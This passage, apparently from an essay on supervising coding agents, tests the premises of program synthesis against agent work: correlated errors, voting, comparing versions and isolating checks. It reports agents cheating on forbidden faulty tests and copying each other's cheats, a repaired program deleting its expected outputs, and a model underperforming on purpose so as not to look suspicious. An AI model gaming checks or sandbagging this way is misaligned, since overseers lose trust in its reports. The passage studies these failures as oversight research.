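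Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Some steps were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case.

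In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from different combinations of agent, model and programming language. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form an obtuse triangle.

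Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting removed nearly all the errors unique to one program but left the ones that programs shared.

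Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 models on 224 contest problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures were also more alike on edge cases, where a supervisor most needs a second opinion.

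It is unclear whether better models err more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, but they used different tasks and a different measure of similarity.

Outside programming, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the right answer was sometimes among the candidates but lost the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

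Agents can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of the team's code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

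Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Honest agents could reduce the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team chat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody posted a warning. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second warning. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

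Cheating would probably spread less in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an honest program could never pass. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

For a supervisor who compares versions, cheating that spreads from agent to agent is worse than a high rate of cheating by separate agents. If one of five separate agents special-cases a test, its program will probably disagree with the other four on some input. If the others see the cheat and write their own versions of it, the disagreement may disappear. Agents meant to provide independent versions should therefore not see each other's code or test results. Separating them doesn't remove the errors they share through training, but using different models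 helps a little.

So the premise is false for agents, as it was for the students. This weakens methods that rely on agreement much more than methods that rely on disagreement. When two versions give different outputs, the supervisor has found something to investigate, no matter how similar the versions are elsewhere.

### Someone can run the candidates and compare them

Flash Fill's candidate programs turn one piece of text into another, so the synthesizer can run them all on every row without changing anything. Most classical synthesizers worked with programs like this, and many agent tasks still involve them.

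Larger systems have state, which is stored information that affects what they do next, and side effects, such as sending an email or charging a credit card. With state, an input is a whole history of operations. A service with ten operations has 100,000 possible sequences of five, before counting the data each operation receives. With side effects, running five versions of a program on a real order could charge the customer five times.

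GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a tool that compares old and new code on live requests. It runs both in random order, records any difference and returns only the old code's result. GitHub used it while rewriting the code that controls who can access a project. Live requests mattered because real data contains errors that nobody would think to put in a test. GitHub used the tool only for operations that read data, since new code that writes to the same database could damage the data.

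Some failures appear only when components interact. *PatchyBFT* (2026) describes using language models to write varied code for a system that keeps several copies of a service in agreement. The researchers found three faulty patches only when they ran differently patched copies together. In three later runs, a combination of patches stopped the system from completing one of its recovery steps.

Supervisors can give each version its own copy of the database and replace outside services with stand-ins that record each attempted email or payment. They can then compare the final data and recorded attempts across versions. I think this makes the premise true often enough to be useful, but a stand-in behaves only as its author expected the real service to behave, and problems that depend on timing or heavy use may not show up. Ron and colleagues leave long-running services with state to future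 work.

A difference between two versions' output doesn't prove that either is wrong. Two correct versions may give new records different IDs or list tied results in a different order, so rejecting every version that differs from a reference would discard correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review that covers both older repair tools and coding agents, recommends treating an unexplained difference as a specific question to investigate.

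### Someone can recognize the right behavior

Most classical methods assumed that the user knew the right output, which was usually reasonable for spreadsheets. But Socrates showed that even students with programming knowledge make mistakes when they answer questions about the right output, so the premise was never completely true.

People can judge a program's output more easily when the example is small. Zhong, Snell and colleagues asked 11 people with no experience of database queries to choose the right output for a tiny database. One question was "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." A faulty query returned first names that appeared among both the cat owners and the dog owners. Even an expert could miss this error in the code, but if Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, it is easy to see that "Alice" is the wrong answer.

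The databases in the study had eight records on average, whereas answering on the original sample databases would have meant looking through tens of thousands. People still chose correctly only 72% of the time, so the method never eliminated a query because of one answer. It used Bayes' rule instead:

new probability of a query ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the query is right

If two queries have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a person who is right 72% of the time chooses the output of the second, the second query's probability rises to 63%, which is too low to decide between them. When each person answered up to three questions and most tasks went to several people, the final choice was correct for 75% of the tasks, compared with 59% for the language model alone. The database experts who had originally written the queries also scored 75%. Their errors included listing only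 one person as the youngest when several were tied.

Some requirements for coding agents can't be shown in a small example. Nobody can tell from eight records whether a service will handle heavy traffic, resist an attacker or be easy to change next year. In other cases, the user hasn't decided what they want. One question in the study was how many friends Kyle has, and some participants wasted time wondering what to do about two students called Kyle.

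The premise therefore holds for many individual behaviors of an agent's program but fails for some of the most important properties of the program as a whole. A supervisor can often split a large question into small ones, but someone has to know which small ones matter. Lahiri lists deciding what to clarify, with reasonable effort, among the open problems in checking AI-written code.

### The check is out of the program's reach

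A Flash Fill program can't open a file, let alone change the user's examples. Classical synthesizers mostly had this protection without anyone planning it, because their languages were so limited.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an exception in which GenProg produced a program that deleted the files containing the expected outputs, which spoiled the comparison. GenProg had no model of what a test is, but the program it was repairing could delete files. The robot controller that made its specification's assumption false is a related case.

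This premise is usually false for coding agents by default, because they can edit the tests they run. It is also the easiest premise to make true, by keeping the tests and the record of the agent's actions where the agent can't change them.

However, an agent can influence a check's result without changing the check. It can read the expected answers and write special cases for them, or submit something that looks plausible to a reviewer. Højmark and colleagues describe a stage of o3 that added irrelevant code because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for it. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

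So the agent has to be kept from reading the check as well as from changing it, and the supervisor shouldn't treat an imperfect score as a sign of honesty. Even then, an agent may guess what the check contains. Isolation still prevents the crudest failures with little effort, and the other techniques can't be trusted without it.

### Removing duplicate customers

Suppose someone asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers" from a company's database. The only duplicates in the visible tests are exact copies of a row. The supervisor has the agent write five versions in separate sessions and runs each one on a separate copy of the real table.

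All five pass the tests, but the request doesn't define a duplicate. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the phrase "filtered by" led language models to write programs that behaved differently. Here the five versions use four rules, and they disagree about three pairs of rows:

| Rows are duplicates if they share | Versions | John and Anna Smith (same email and phone) | Priya Patel twice (same phone, different emails) | Wei Chen twice (different emails and phones) |
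|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1 and 2 | Removes one | Keeps both | Keeps both |
| Name and email | 3 | Keeps both | Keeps both | Keeps both |
| Name | 4 | Keeps both | Removes one | Removes one |
| Name and phone | 5 | Keeps both | Removes one | Keeps both |

If the versions are equally likely to be right, a question about the Smiths or about Priya Patel yields 0.97 bits of information, and one about Wei Chen yields 0.72. The supervisor shows the user the two Smith rows and asks whether one should be deleted. The user explains that the Smiths are married and share an email address, so both rows must stay. This rules out versions 1 and 2, which would have deleted a customer from every couple with a shared email address.

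The user then says the two Priya Patel rows refer to the same person, who changed her email address, which rules out version 3. The two Wei Chens turn out to be different people, which rules out version 4 and leaves version 5.

The supervisor turns the first answer into a held-out test with invented customers. Lena and Tom Berg share an email address and a phone number, and both must still be in the table after the program runs. The names are new so that a program with a special case for the Smiths would fail. The test stays on a machine that the agent can't access. If another agent later speeds up the code by comparing only email addresses, the test will fail.

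The process misses an error that all five versions share. Maria Lopez has two rows with identical details, each with its own orders. Every version deletes the newer row, and the database then automatically deletes its orders. The user wanted those orders moved to the remaining row. Because the versions agree, the process generates no question for the user, and the held-out test checks only the customers.

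Removing duplicate customers shouldn't reduce the number of orders, so comparing the order counts before and after would reveal the loss. This check works even if all the versions agree, but somebody has to think to check the orders.

### What each technique needs

In the table below, "yes" means that the technique becomes unreliable if the premise fails. Ranking and questions work only if at least one candidate is good. Held-out tests and formal specifications don't need a good candidate, because they can reject all of them. But held-out tests lose value if the agent has trained on them or on very similar tests.

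A stronger formal specification doesn't require anyone to run the candidates, but someone still has to check that it describes the right behavior. Lahiri also lists two other problems as unsolved, scaling beyond benchmark problems and specifying what a change to existing software should do.

| Premise | Ranking | Questions | Held-out tests | Stronger formal specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intended program is among the candidates | Yes | Yes, at least for each decision | No | No |
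| Nothing has shaped the generator to please the check | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only where the specification has gaps |
| The candidates err independently | If it ranks by agreement | Partly, since one candidate must differ | No, but a model that writes both tests and code can repeat its mistake | No, but a model that writes both specification and code can repeat its mistake |
| Someone can run and compare the candidates | If it ranks by output | Yes | Yes, though running one is enough | No |
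| Someone can recognize the right behavior | No | Yes | Yes, when writing the tests | Yes, when checking the specification |
| The check is out of the program's reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
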